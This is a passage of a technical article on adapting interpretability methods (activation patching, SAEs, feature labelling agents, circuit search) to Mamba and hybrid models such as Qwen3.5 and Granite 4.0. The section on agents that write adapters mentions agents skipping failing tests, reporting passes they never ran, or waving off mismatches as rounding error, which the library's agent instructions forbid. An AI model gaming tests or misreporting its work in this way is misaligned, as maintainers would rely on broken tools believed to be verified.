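They then traced which position supplied the information. Patching the input to layer 17's recurrent state at B had almost no effect, but patching it at the token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. This is because a Mamba layer uses a convolution to blend each token with the three preceding tokens before updating its state. At the token after B, the blend contains both A and B, and the layer stores them together.

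Wang, Ge and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" motif. They saw it again in a preliminary look at indirect object identification, where information about each name entered the state one token late. In "When Mary and John went to the store", Mary would enter at "and" and John at "went". Mamba could in principle store a token immediately, and they do not know why it doesn't.

The functional correspondence, in Trott's terms, is good because both models combine a token with its predecessor, store the pair and look it up later. But a researcher whose patching script assumes that a token's information enters the state at the token's own position would find nothing in Mamba, and could wrongly conclude that the circuit was absent.

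Induction is also a favourable test case. Trott considers it especially likely to recur because tracking earlier tokens helps so directly in predicting the next one. Wang, Ge and colleagues cover one circuit in detail and acknowledge that their comparison is qualitative.

### A new mechanism in hybrid models

Studying transformers and RNNs separately can't show how softmax and recurrent layers divide the work in a hybrid. Earlier research had mostly credited the softmax layers with retrieving details from the text and treated the recurrent layers as compressed memory. Zeng and colleagues found that the recurrent layers also determine what the softmax layers retrieve.

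The researchers gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. To find where retrieval happens, they cut the network off after each layer in turn. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers, retrieval was no better than guessing until they included layer 19, a softmax layer they call the reader. With that layer, the shortened model recovered about two-thirds of the full model's advantage over guessing.

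Zeng and colleagues then intervened on each block of consecutive recurrent layers, of which Qwen3.5-9B has eight, in two ways:

- Removal sets the output of the block's recurrent layers to zero, leaving the MLPs and all softmax layers intact. It tests whether the model needs the block.
- A transplant uses two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, say about "banana" and "ginger". The researchers copy the block's output at the last token of the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. If the model then gives banana's value, the block's output determines what the model retrieves.

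Removing the earliest block (layers 0 to 2) reduced accuracy to 0.01, but transplanting its output at the last token never changed the answer. Zeng and colleagues call it the Encode block, because its role in this task is to preserve the identity of each token. Replacing it with a fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, kept accuracy at 1.00 but raised perplexity on ordinary language modelling from 10.6 to 44.7.

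The block just before the reader (layers 16 to 18) showed the opposite pattern. Removing it left accuracy at 1.00 on the main prompt format, yet transplanting its output redirected retrieval in 97% to 99% of cases across three formats. No other block had this effect. Zeng and colleagues call it the Address block. Removing the block didn't reduce accuracy because later softmax layers compensated, but the reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06.

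The Address block could have affected either the reader's query or the keys. To find out which, the researchers recomputed the reader's attention with the query from a run without the block, and the correct entry ranked first in only about half of the prompts. When they used the keys from that run instead, the correct entry always ranked first. The block therefore mainly builds the query. Copying only the block's recurrent state, shortly before the last token, redirected retrieval in 99% of cases, so the state carries the information about what to look up.

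Zeng and colleagues also tried swapping Address blocks between the Qwen3.5 and Granite model families, which two companies trained independently. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, while Granite uses Mamba-2, which has a different update rule. The researchers fitted linear maps to translate between the models' activations but did not change any weights.

| Source of the block → model receiving it | Accuracy with block removed | With donor block, recurrent output zeroed | With full donor block |
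|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The middle columns show accuracy when the donor's recurrent layers contributed nothing. It stayed low, so the fitted maps were not solving the task themselves. The transplant in the last row partly failed. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.75 with its own block under the same conditions, which exclude help from later layers. Granite 4.0-7B splits the task across two Address blocks with a softmax layer between them, and the researchers transplanted the blocks without that layer.

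The swaps are good evidence that two hybrid families share a mechanism, so work on one could shorten the work on the other. Model size may disrupt that mechanism more than the type of recurrent layer does. In Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Zeng and colleagues could not redirect retrieval by transplanting any single block. Transplanting several together succeeded in 98% and 75% of cases, respectively.

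The study also shows how a rebuild could miss part of a mechanism. Gather-and-aggregate, an earlier account of retrieval, describes heads that collect information about each entry and heads that combine it into an answer. The Encode block resembles the gathering step and the reader does the aggregating, but the account has no direct counterpart to the Address block. Someone searching Qwen3.5-9B for known retrieval heads could have found the reader, confirmed that it attends to the correct entry, and stopped without finding the Address block.

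Routine tests might have missed the gap, because removing the block left accuracy unchanged and transplanting any one of its three layers never changed the answer. Zeng and colleagues found the mechanism by asking what the recurrent layers contribute and treating consecutive layers as one unit.

In GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task, some heads change the name movers' queries, which steers them away from "John". A researcher who knew this transformer result might have asked what sets the reader's query, but the result wouldn't have shown which layers to examine.

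### How much needs rebuilding

These experiments leave out much of what is new in current models, including attention residuals and compressed attention, and the Address block comes from one artificial task. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have also adapted knowledge editing and circuit evaluations to recurrent models, with varying success. They list basic open questions, including how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes across state updates. Some designs would also require a new measure of behaviour. Most circuit studies rely on the score of the next token, but diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so that score no longer captures what the model is doing.

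Some of the rebuilding work has little to do with architecture, because researchers have to retrain SAEs, lenses, probes and steering vectors for each new model, even another standard transformer. In the table, "needs finding anew" includes this routine work.

| Method or finding | Carries over | Needs adapting | Needs finding anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The procedure, with somewhat weaker effects in Mamba and RWKV | Steering through the recurrent state | The vectors |
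| Logit and tuned lenses | To models with a single residual stream | For several streams or attention residuals | The tuned lens's layer-by-layer maps |
| Probes for hidden knowledge | The training procedure, in Mamba | Little, in the models tested | The probes |
| SAE features | Most simple features, between Pythia and Mamba | Ways of matching complex features | The dictionary and its labels |
| Activation patching | The basic experiment | The units and token positions to patch | The results |
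| Induction circuit | The algorithm | Tests that allow for Mamba's one-token delay | The layers involved |
| Retrieval in hybrids | Lookup by softmax layers; the Address mechanism between Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 | The number of Address blocks in larger models | The Address mechanism, for anyone starting from gather-and-aggregate |
| Head and neuron addresses | Nothing | Nothing | All of them, even after retraining the same architecture |

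## Connecting the tools and labelling features in a new model

Rebuilding interpretability tools for a new model starts with code that can read the model's activations while it runs and change them on request. Researchers need this code to patch layers or to train dictionaries of features, such as SAEs. They can then have language models label the features. Agents now do part of this work, and some of it already extends to hybrid models.

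### One adapter per architecture

Researchers often access a model's activations through TransformerLens, the library that Haklay and colleagues' agent uses. It adds hooks to the model, which are points where a researcher's code can save or replace an activation.

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens contained their own implementation of a transformer, so interpretability code written once worked on every supported model. But contributors had to fit each new architecture into that implementation by hand. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), this took a lot of work, any difference from the original code could cause bugs, and support lagged behind the models people wanted to study.

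Version 3.0, released in April 2026, runs the original code instead. Developers of open models usually publish an implementation through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains a software library for running them. TransformerLens now loads that implementation and wraps it. Each architecture needs only an adapter, which lists where the original code keeps each part. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* gives the mappings for Llama, Meta's family of open models, and for GPT-2:

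| Part | Name in Llama's code | Name in GPT-2's code |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | model.embed_tokens | transformer.wte |
| Stack of layers | model.layers | transformer.h |
| Attention | self_attn | attn |
| Query | q_proj | part of c_attn, which also computes keys and values |
| Unembedding | lm_head | lm_head |

An adapter also records settings, such as the type of normalisation, and rules for reshaping weights that the original code stores in an unusual layout. With this design, support grew from about two dozen model families at the release of version 2.0 to 48 architectures, covering about 9,000 models. Larson calls support for state-space and hybrid models a rough proof of concept and lists full compatibility as a goal for the following year.

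Adapters are fairly easy to write because most new models resemble old ones. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* tells contributors to start from the closest existing adapter and note every difference. It discourages adding new types of component unless the model computes something fundamentally different.

A hedge has to cover that exception. The specification's catalogue has components for several kinds of attention, MLPs, expert routing and vision encoders. It has none for attention residuals like those in Kimi K3, or for recurrent layers, although TransformerLens has adapters for Mamba. Someone has to design these components before an adapter can refer to them.

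### Agents that write adapters

Larson also announced a tool that would have Claude draft an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture. He described it as a step towards automating the whole job. TransformerLens' instructions for coding agents, *AGENTS.md*, now list a command for this, /add-model-support, which takes the model's name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can run the command, and other agents can follow the same procedure from written instructions.

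The instructions also try to prevent agents from making unfinished work look finished. Agents must not skip a failing test to get a clean result, report a pass without running the test, or dismiss a numerical mismatch as rounding error without evidence. A real bug can cause a small mismatch that looks the same as rounding error.

By September 2026 the repository's history, in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, included a batch of more than ten new adapters with Claude Fable 5 as co-author. Three of them are for models with recurrent layers:

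- The adapter for the mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3.5 combines the hybrid layers of one existing adapter with the expert routing of another.
- FalconMamba's adapter reuses the one for Mamba and adds a normalisation step inside the recurrent layer. One test turns this step off to confirm that it matters. The mismatch with the original model then rises from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001.
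- Bamba, an IBM hybrid, exposed an old assumption in the library. The code for generating text passed the model's memory along in the form that Mamba expects, which made hybrids crash. The same batch of changes fixed this.

This is good evidence that agents can help extend the tools to recurrent and hybrid models. However, crediting an agent as co-author doesn't show how much of the work a person did, and all three adapters build on parts already in the library. Writing a component for an entirely new kind of layer would be a harder test.

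According to AGENTS.md, any minor release of Hugging Face's library can break the adapter's mappings, so someone also has to keep testing and repairing them after the adapter is finished.

### What matching the original model proves

A new adapter needs a test that the wrapped model gives the same next-token scores as the original. A separate program, verify_models, compares the two models' activations in four phases and scores each phase. The creation guide recommends using small variants for this, preferably with no more than 7 billion parameters. The adapter for Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts models matched its original exactly, but on a tiny test model. The repository lists the 35-billion-parameter versions as still waiting for a check on larger hardware.

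Matching scores are weak evidence that the hooks are right. Because version 3.0 runs the original code, a wrapper with no hooks would also match perfectly.

Comparing individual components catches more errors. GLM-4.7-Flash, like many models, encodes word order by rotating pairs of numbers in its queries and keys, and models differ in which numbers they pair. TransformerLens read the setting for this pairing but never applied it, so its reconstruction of the attention layer differed from the original by about 0.005. The agent-assisted batch corrected the error. DeepSeek-V3's existing adapter used the same faulty code in its component tests, and its test suite had apparently not caught the error.

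Even a perfect match on every component doesn't show that the hooks are in useful places. In June 2026, the Mamba hooks listed in the TransformerLens README covered the layer's projections (the matrix multiplications before and after the recurrence) and its convolution, but not the recurrent state. Hooks attach most easily to the inputs and outputs of named modules, and the state exists only inside a module's calculation. Wang, Ge and colleagues patched that state to find Mamba's induction circuit, so someone relying on the listed hooks could run a correctly wrapped Mamba and still have no direct way to repeat their experiment.

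For Mamba-2, TransformerLens can calculate a table of how much each token contributes to each later one, which researchers can compare with a transformer's attention pattern. The repository's history also mentions an optional mode in which TransformerLens computes Mamba's recurrence itself. This mode brings back some of the hand-written reimplementation that version 3.0 was meant to remove, and with it the risk of small errors.

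According to the README, the standard check, verify_models, didn't cover state-space models in June because it expected a transformer's hook names, normalisation and layer structure. The developers tested Mamba with 81 separate tests instead. The later batch includes verify_models scores for FalconMamba, so coverage has since improved. But a rebuild may have to include the checks as well as the tools.

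### Training feature dictionaries on hybrids

Once researchers can record activations, they can train SAEs on them. Let x be a model's activation vector at one token. The SAE calculates

f = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The list f says how active each feature is. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from the active features, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction error,

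‖x − x̂‖², with at most k non-zero entries in f

Without the limit on k, a large dictionary could rebuild x perfectly while using thousands of features at once, and the list of active features would be no easier to read than x itself. Other SAEs replace the fixed limit with a penalty, added to the error, that grows with the total activity in f.

This objective doesn't refer to attention, so the same recipe should work on any model that produces a vector at each token. Alibaba's Qwen team tested this on a large scale by using a single pipeline to train SAEs for seven models, four of which are hybrids (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026).

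| Model | Type | Layers | Features per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Transformer | 28 | 32K |
| Qwen3-8B | Transformer | 36 | 64K |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Transformer with experts | 48 | 32K or 128K |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Hybrid | 24 | 32K |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Hybrid | 32 | 64K |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Hybrid | 64 | 80K |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Hybrid with experts | 40 | 32K or 128K |

K stands for 1,024. Each model has two groups of SAEs, for 14 groups in all. In the models without experts, the two groups differ only in k, which is 50 or 100. In the models with experts, the group with the larger dictionary also has the larger k. Each group has one SAE per layer, so the release contains 544 SAEs with about 37 million features in total.

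In Qwen3.5-9B, an SAE turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into a list of 65,536 possible features, of which 50 or 100 are active. Each layer's SAE has its own dictionary, so a feature from layer 10 gives no direct information about layer 11.

The Qwen team reports that almost all the SAEs ended up with a negligible number of dead features, which never activate and so waste part of the dictionary. The team also used features to change what models do. For instance, when a model answering an English prompt slipped into Chinese, suppressing one Chinese-language feature removed the Chinese text. However, both steering examples in the report use Qwen3 models, which are ordinary transformers, so they don't show that features found in a hybrid control its behaviour equally well.

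Some settings still need attention for each model. The team removed activations with extremely large values before training because a few of them can dominate the reconstruction error. They were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen-Scope doesn't give the exact threshold, which makes its reconstruction scores harder to reproduce.

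That paper also scored other released SAEs by how much of the variation in the activations they fail to reconstruct. A layer 6 SAE for Gemma-2-2B, from Google's Gemma Scope, left 22.6% unexplained in total, and 23.8% by a measure meant to capture content without the massive activations. Labels for an SAE's features can't describe what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### The recurrent state is still missing

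Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with four other collections of SAEs, for Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which also cover the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. None of these models has recurrent layers, so none of the five collections includes a dictionary for a recurrent state.

A dictionary on the residual stream can show what enters and leaves a recurrent layer at each token, but not what the layer's memory holds in between. This gap matters because Zeng and colleagues could redirect Qwen3.5-9B's retrieval by copying only a recurrent state. A researcher using Qwen-Scope could look for signs of the copied information in the residual stream, but could not decode the recurrent state itself.

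Training an SAE on the state is possible in principle, but the size of the state is an obstacle. Suppose a head's keys and values have 128 numbers each. Its state is then a 128 × 128 matrix with 16,384 entries, four times as many as the residual vector of Qwen3.5-9B. At Qwen-Scope's usual ratio of 16 features per entry, the dictionary would have 262,144 features. The two weight matrices of the SAE would contain

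2 × 16,384 × 262,144 ≈ 8.6 billion numbers

That is nearly as many as the whole model has, for the state of one head.

Training the dictionary on the keys and values that the layer writes into the state would involve less data, only 256 numbers per head and token. But the dictionary would then describe what the layer stored at each token and miss what it later erased. Features of the full state might also stay active over long passages, because the states of neighbouring tokens overlap heavily. The text around an activation would then be less useful for working out what the feature means.

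An outside group may not need the developer's help to train dictionaries. Qwen-Scope used the company's private training data, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained on a public dataset, FineWeb-Edu, for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. These SAEs cover attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. The same approach should work for the output of a recurrent layer, which is an ordinary vector at each token.

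### From features to labels

The features in a trained SAE are numbered but not labelled. Researchers usually label them with the loop OpenAI used on GPT-2's neurons, in which one language model writes a description and another tests it by predicting activations. OpenAI's scoring model had to predict how strongly the neuron activated at each token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen, Juang and Belrose, 2025) introduced two simpler tests that later work has adapted. In detection, the model judges whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

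A standard score for detection is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of activating passages that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test uses five passages that activate the feature and five that don't. If the model finds four of the five activating passages and makes no false alarms, precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. With so few passages, one miss lowers F1 from 1 to 0.89, so a small difference in F1 between two labels is weak evidence that one is better.

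The labelling loop uses only text and activation strengths, so it doesn't matter whether attention or recurrence produced the activations. This makes it the easiest part of a rebuild to move to a new architecture. It would still have its weaknesses there, including the high error rates researchers found in the early GPT-2 labels. A good score shows only that a label predicts when a feature is active, not what the model uses the feature for.

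### An agent that tests its own labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando try to improve on one-shot labels in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. Their system, InterpAgent, has one loop for explaining features and another for finding them.

The explaining loop starts with one or more candidate labels. For each label, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then runs them through the model. It ranks the labels on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts. It then looks at where the best label did badly, writes new labels and repeats the process. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as having several meanings.

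One feature in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model had a one-shot label about knowledge and understanding, particularly of technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the text was in informal French. Its best label raised the detection score from 0.89 to 1.00 and the fuzzing score from 0 to 0.75, but a measure of how well each label fitted the activating examples fell from 0.77 to 0.71. The best label came from the second round of revision, and the two later rounds produced worse ones.

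Across a larger set of features, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often the original label ranked first and how often one of up to four revisions did. The same language model wrote all the labels.

| Model writing the labels | Original label ranked first | A revision ranked first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

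Their results don't establish their conclusion that refinement consistently beats one-shot labelling, because one original label competes with four revisions. If all five were equally good, the original would come first 20% of the time, which is close to the results for Gemini and Claude. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first much more often than that, and more often than any single round of revision.

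The breakdown for Gemini in one layer supports the same conclusion. The original won for 20.5% of features, and the four revisions won for 24.5%, 17.5%, 17.5% and 20.0%, which is roughly what picking a winner at random would produce.

The agent may still be useful. Choosing the best of five tested labels should give a better label on average than accepting the first one untested, and in the French example, a revision corrected an obvious omission. But a fairer comparison would give the one-shot method five attempts too and use the same tests to choose the best. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the agent's reasoning about its failures helps or whether five attempts are simply better than one. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Haklay and colleagues' one-shot labeller did about as well as their agent on circuit components.

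All three language models in the comparison are well over a year old, and newer ones may revise labels better. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that the agent has more trouble writing informative tests for abstract and context-dependent features. The comparison of Pythia and Mamba also gave its weakest evidence of a match across architectures for these features.

### Searching for features without labelling them all

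InterpAgent's other loop, FeatureFinder, is for researchers who know what they want to find but not where it is. They supply groups of prompts, such as one group for each language. The system records how active each feature is on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar activations, and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active in one group than in the others. A language model then removes features that are too general or irrelevant.

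This last filter removes most of the remaining candidates. For Semitic languages, the statistical tests returned 3,394 candidates and the language model kept 6. For Germanic languages, it kept 30 of 753. In a search of three layers of Gemma-2-2B for features related to harmful content, four features remained.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran the search on a model without an SAE, a small GPT-2-style transformer trained on Python code. Most of the model's weights are zero, which tends to make single neurons easier to interpret. Researchers had already identified four neurons that help the model close quotation marks correctly, and FeatureFinder found two of them. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotes, so that neuron didn't distinguish the groups of prompts that the search compared. The other appears in activations that the search didn't cover.

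The search took less than two minutes, compared with about one researcher-day for the original analysis. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's speed advantage, because the researchers had also worked out how the neurons fit together in a circuit.

This result matters for new architectures because it shows that the method needs only a number for each unit and prompt. In principle, those units could be entries of a recurrent state. But Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested only transformers, and their system reads activations through TransformerLens and a companion library for SAEs, so it needs a working adapter before it can start on a new model. It also finds only the distinctions that someone thought to put into the prompts. Finding a feature that nobody anticipated would still require labelling the dictionary.

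### The cost of 100,000 labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the resources both approaches used on 26 features with GPT-4o mini. A one-shot label took 1 call to the language model, 727 tokens and 7.4 seconds, and cost about $0.0002. The agent took 13 calls, 16,867 tokens and 176.3 seconds, and cost $0.0061, or 34 times as much.

For a dictionary of 100,000 features, this gives

one-shot: 100,000 × $0.0002 = $20

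agent: 100,000 × $0.0061 = $610

The $20 pays for labels without any scores, so a careful user would spend more to test them.

A stronger model costs more. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list May 2026 prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini, and $10 and $40 for GPT-5.4. They project that the agent with GPT-5.4 would cost $0.124 per feature, or about $12,400 for 100,000 features.

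That projection is probably too low. The same method gives $0.002 per feature for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the $0.0061 that they measured. Since both of GPT-5.4's prices are about 67 times higher, a better estimate from the measured cost is

$0.0061 × 67 ≈ $0.41 per feature, or about $41,000 for 100,000 features

This assumes that GPT-5.4 would use as many tokens as GPT-4o mini did. With either model, the figures include only the cost of the language model that writes and tests the labels, not the cost of training the SAE or running the new model to collect activations.

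The time needed is manageable if the work runs in parallel. The agent would take about 204 days to label 100,000 features one after another, but 100 copies working at once would finish in about two days. One-shot labelling at the same scale would take about two hours.

*AnyBottle* called the older MAIA agent impractical for dictionaries with thousands of features. With a cheap language model, that objection no longer applies to a dictionary of 100,000 features, but the dictionary for just one layer of Qwen3.5-27B is almost that large. Labelling one complete set of dictionaries for all 64 layers, about 5.2 million features, would cost roughly $1,000 with one-shot labels from GPT-4o mini, $32,000 with the agent and the same model, and $2.1 million with the agent and GPT-5.4. At the highest price, it makes sense to label every feature cheaply first and use the agent only on those that matter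 for a particular question.

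## Locating circuits built from unfamiliar components

A circuit is a set of model parts that work together to produce a behaviour, such as choosing "Mary" over "John". Feature labels don't reveal which parts those are. Programs have been able to search for circuits since ACDC in 2023, but only among parts that somebody has defined, so somebody has to define the new parts of a new architecture first.

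### How a program searches for a circuit

The search needs a graph of the model and two prompts with different right answers, such as two versions of the Mary and John sentence. Each node in the graph is a component, and each edge carries one component's output to the input of a later one. The program then takes three steps:

1. It scores each edge by how much the behaviour depends on it.
2. It keeps the most important edges and cuts the rest.
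3. It runs the model on the first prompt, gives every cut edge its value from the second prompt, and checks whether the behaviour survives.

In a model with a residual stream, the input to component j is a sum that includes the output of component i. Patching the edge between them takes one subtraction and one addition:

patched input to j = input to j − output of i + output of i on the second prompt

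ACDC combines the first two steps by patching edges one at a time and cutting as it goes, which is slow. In *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), it needed between about 3,400 and 20,000 model runs for each of ten behaviours of GPT-2 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these experiments with an estimate. According to Zhang and colleagues, it takes only two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. A gradient measures how quickly M, the measure of success, changes as an activation changes. If a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, then

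effect of patching ≈ (a − a′) · (gradient of M with respect to a)

For an edge, a is the sender's output and the gradient is the one at the receiver's input.

Suppose M is Mary's lead over John, the activation is (2, 1) on the first prompt and (0.5, 2) on the second, and the gradient is (0.8, −0.3). The estimate is

(2 − 0.5) × 0.8 + (1 − 2) × (−0.3) = 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5

so patching should reduce Mary's lead by about 1.5.

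This assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the two activations, which is often false. If M = 3 × min(a, 1), M stops growing once a reaches 1. Patching a from 2 to 0 lowers M by 3, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP would score the component as irrelevant. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. With points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 1.2 and the estimate is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, much closer to the actual change of 3. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

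### What the benchmark scores mean

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that compares these methods on indirect object identification, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It scores a circuit by its faithfulness:

f = (M(circuit) − M(empty circuit)) / (M(full model) − M(empty circuit))

In the empty circuit, every edge carries its value from the second prompt. Suppose Mary's lead is 3 in the full model and −3 in the empty circuit. A circuit with a lead of 1.5 then has a faithfulness of 0.75, and one with a lead of 9 has a faithfulness of 2. A circuit's lead can exceed the full model's because the circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer.

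MIB calculates f for circuits of ten sizes and summarises the results with two metrics. CPR is roughly the average of f across sizes, so values above 1 improve the score. CMD is roughly the average distance between f and 1, so the best score is 0 and values above 1 make it worse.

EAP-IG did best overall among the methods Mueller and colleagues tested. Its CMD was 0.00 to 0.04 on indirect objects and arithmetic, but 0.22 on the harder science questions, where random circuits scored 0.74. In a competition later that year, teams improved on these scores by combining several methods or by dropping edges whose effects varied from prompt to prompt. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner, since the best method depended on the metric.

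By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) led the benchmark with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a single ranking of all the components (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, *Matryoshka attribution*, 2026). At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, patches most of the components ranked below that cutoff, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the right answer.

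A CPR of 5.6 means the circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer, so it is weak evidence that they reproduce what the model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) found considerable overshooting in MAttr's circuits. The paper's own method, JuntaLearner, beat MAttr on CMD in MIB's public test set.

JuntaLearner also addresses backup components, which methods that score parts one at a time tend to misjudge. In GPT-2 small, patching the main name movers as a group had an effect of only 0.14, because the backups took over, while patching the backups had an effect of 0.74. Ranking by these scores would put the backups above the main name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held samples of later components at their normal values, so that they couldn't compensate, the main group scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. JuntaLearner applies this idea to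 many sets of heads and learns which sets matter.

Gradient methods take little compute, but they tend to need larger circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG, a gradient method, with ACDC using circuits of the size ACDC found. In the four larger models it covers, the EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99%.

All four language models in MIB are transformers, so the leaderboard can't show which method would work best on a hybrid.

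### Choosing the nodes and edges

These methods search a graph whose nodes and edges must already be defined. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), later work adopted ACDC's graph as its standard, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the residual stream connecting them.

The choice of unit makes a large difference even in a transformer. In MIB's indirect-object task, EAP-IG scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on CMD when it selected edges, and between 0.19 and 0.27 when it selected whole nodes, probably because keeping a node also means keeping all its outgoing edges. Some researchers use much smaller nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds circuits from single neurons, and Arora and colleagues also apply MAttr to SAE features.

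Recurrent layers require more decisions about the graph's nodes and edges. An attention head moves information directly from one token to another, so a graph can include an edge from "Mary" to the last word. In a recurrent layer, that information passes through the state at every token in between, along with everything else the state holds. A node could be the whole layer, the state after a particular token, or one channel of that state, and each choice could lead to a different circuit.

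Changes to the residual stream affect a circuit's edges. In Kimi K3, replacing one layer's output can also change the weights that later layers give to other layers' outputs. Whoever patches an edge has to decide whether to let those weights change or hold them fixed.

Some refinements of the gradient estimate, such as AttnLRP, GIM and RelP, also depend on the architecture. Arora and colleagues point out that these three rely on manual changes to how gradients pass through transformer components. A recurrent layer would need its own changes.

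### The indirect-object circuit in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, had to make these choices by hand. They studied a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters, using prompts with three names. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the right answer is Lucas. The model answered about 96% of such prompts correctly.

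Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's simplest graph of Mamba has one node per layer, plus the input and the output. Because Mamba has an ordinary residual stream, every node can have an edge to every later one. This makes 1,225 edges, compared with about 32,000 in the usual graph of GPT-2 small. Patching showed that layers 0 and 39 mattered most. To find which layers move information between tokens, they blocked this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until the model could do the task again. Layer 39 was always among the restored layers, while layer 0 was needed in only 18% of cases. So layer 0 seems to process each token mostly on its own, and layer 39 is a bottleneck for information about the names.

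A graph of whole layers can't show what happens inside layer 39, so the layer was divided into its convolution, its recurrence and a path that skips both. The convolution was also split into slices, one for the current token and one for each preceding token it uses.

Layer 39 appeared to store each name one token late, and either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have caused the shift. At the position after a name, the slice for the current token should matter if an earlier layer had moved the names, while the slice for the previous token should matter if layer 39 had moved them. Patching the slices supported the second explanation. Wang, Ge and colleagues found the same delay in Mamba's induction circuit.

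Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then tried changing a name at that later position by subtracting the average activation for one name from the recurrence's input and adding the average for another. This produced the intended answer more than 95% of the time. It worked across the first three name positions but much less well between those and the last two, where names appear for the second time. Some earlier layer must therefore mark repeated names, but they did not work out how.

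They also adapted EAP to the task. Ordinary EAP sums an edge's estimated effect over all tokens, which hides at which token the information moves. Their version, positional EAP, keeps a separate score for each token. A binary search then found the smallest set of edges that kept accuracy at 85%. Removing every remaining connection out of layer 39 except those at the last token reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%, so the layer passes on its result almost entirely at that token.

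Finally, they ran ACDC on a smaller graph that included the parts inside each layer. The pruned circuit reached 88% accuracy on new prompts and reproduced the one-token shift. This is good evidence that automatic search works on a recurrent model once people have drawn a suitable graph.

The model's specification is not enough to draw that graph. It lists four slices for the convolution, but the one that reaches back three tokens was always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in the training code.

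### When the unit changes from channel to head

Even a new version of the same architecture can change the natural unit of analysis. Mamba uses a gate to set how strongly each token writes to the state. The original Mamba computes this gate separately for each channel, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 5,120 channels per layer. Mamba-2, the recurrent layer in Granite 4.0, groups channels into heads that share a gate. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model has 80 heads per layer.

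*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tested how this affects localisation. The gates respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker at the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang selected 254 Mamba-2 heads whose gates responded specifically to the start marker, and a second set of 254 with the strongest activations. The two sets shared only 13 heads, but disabling either set harmed the model's predictions much more than disabling random heads.

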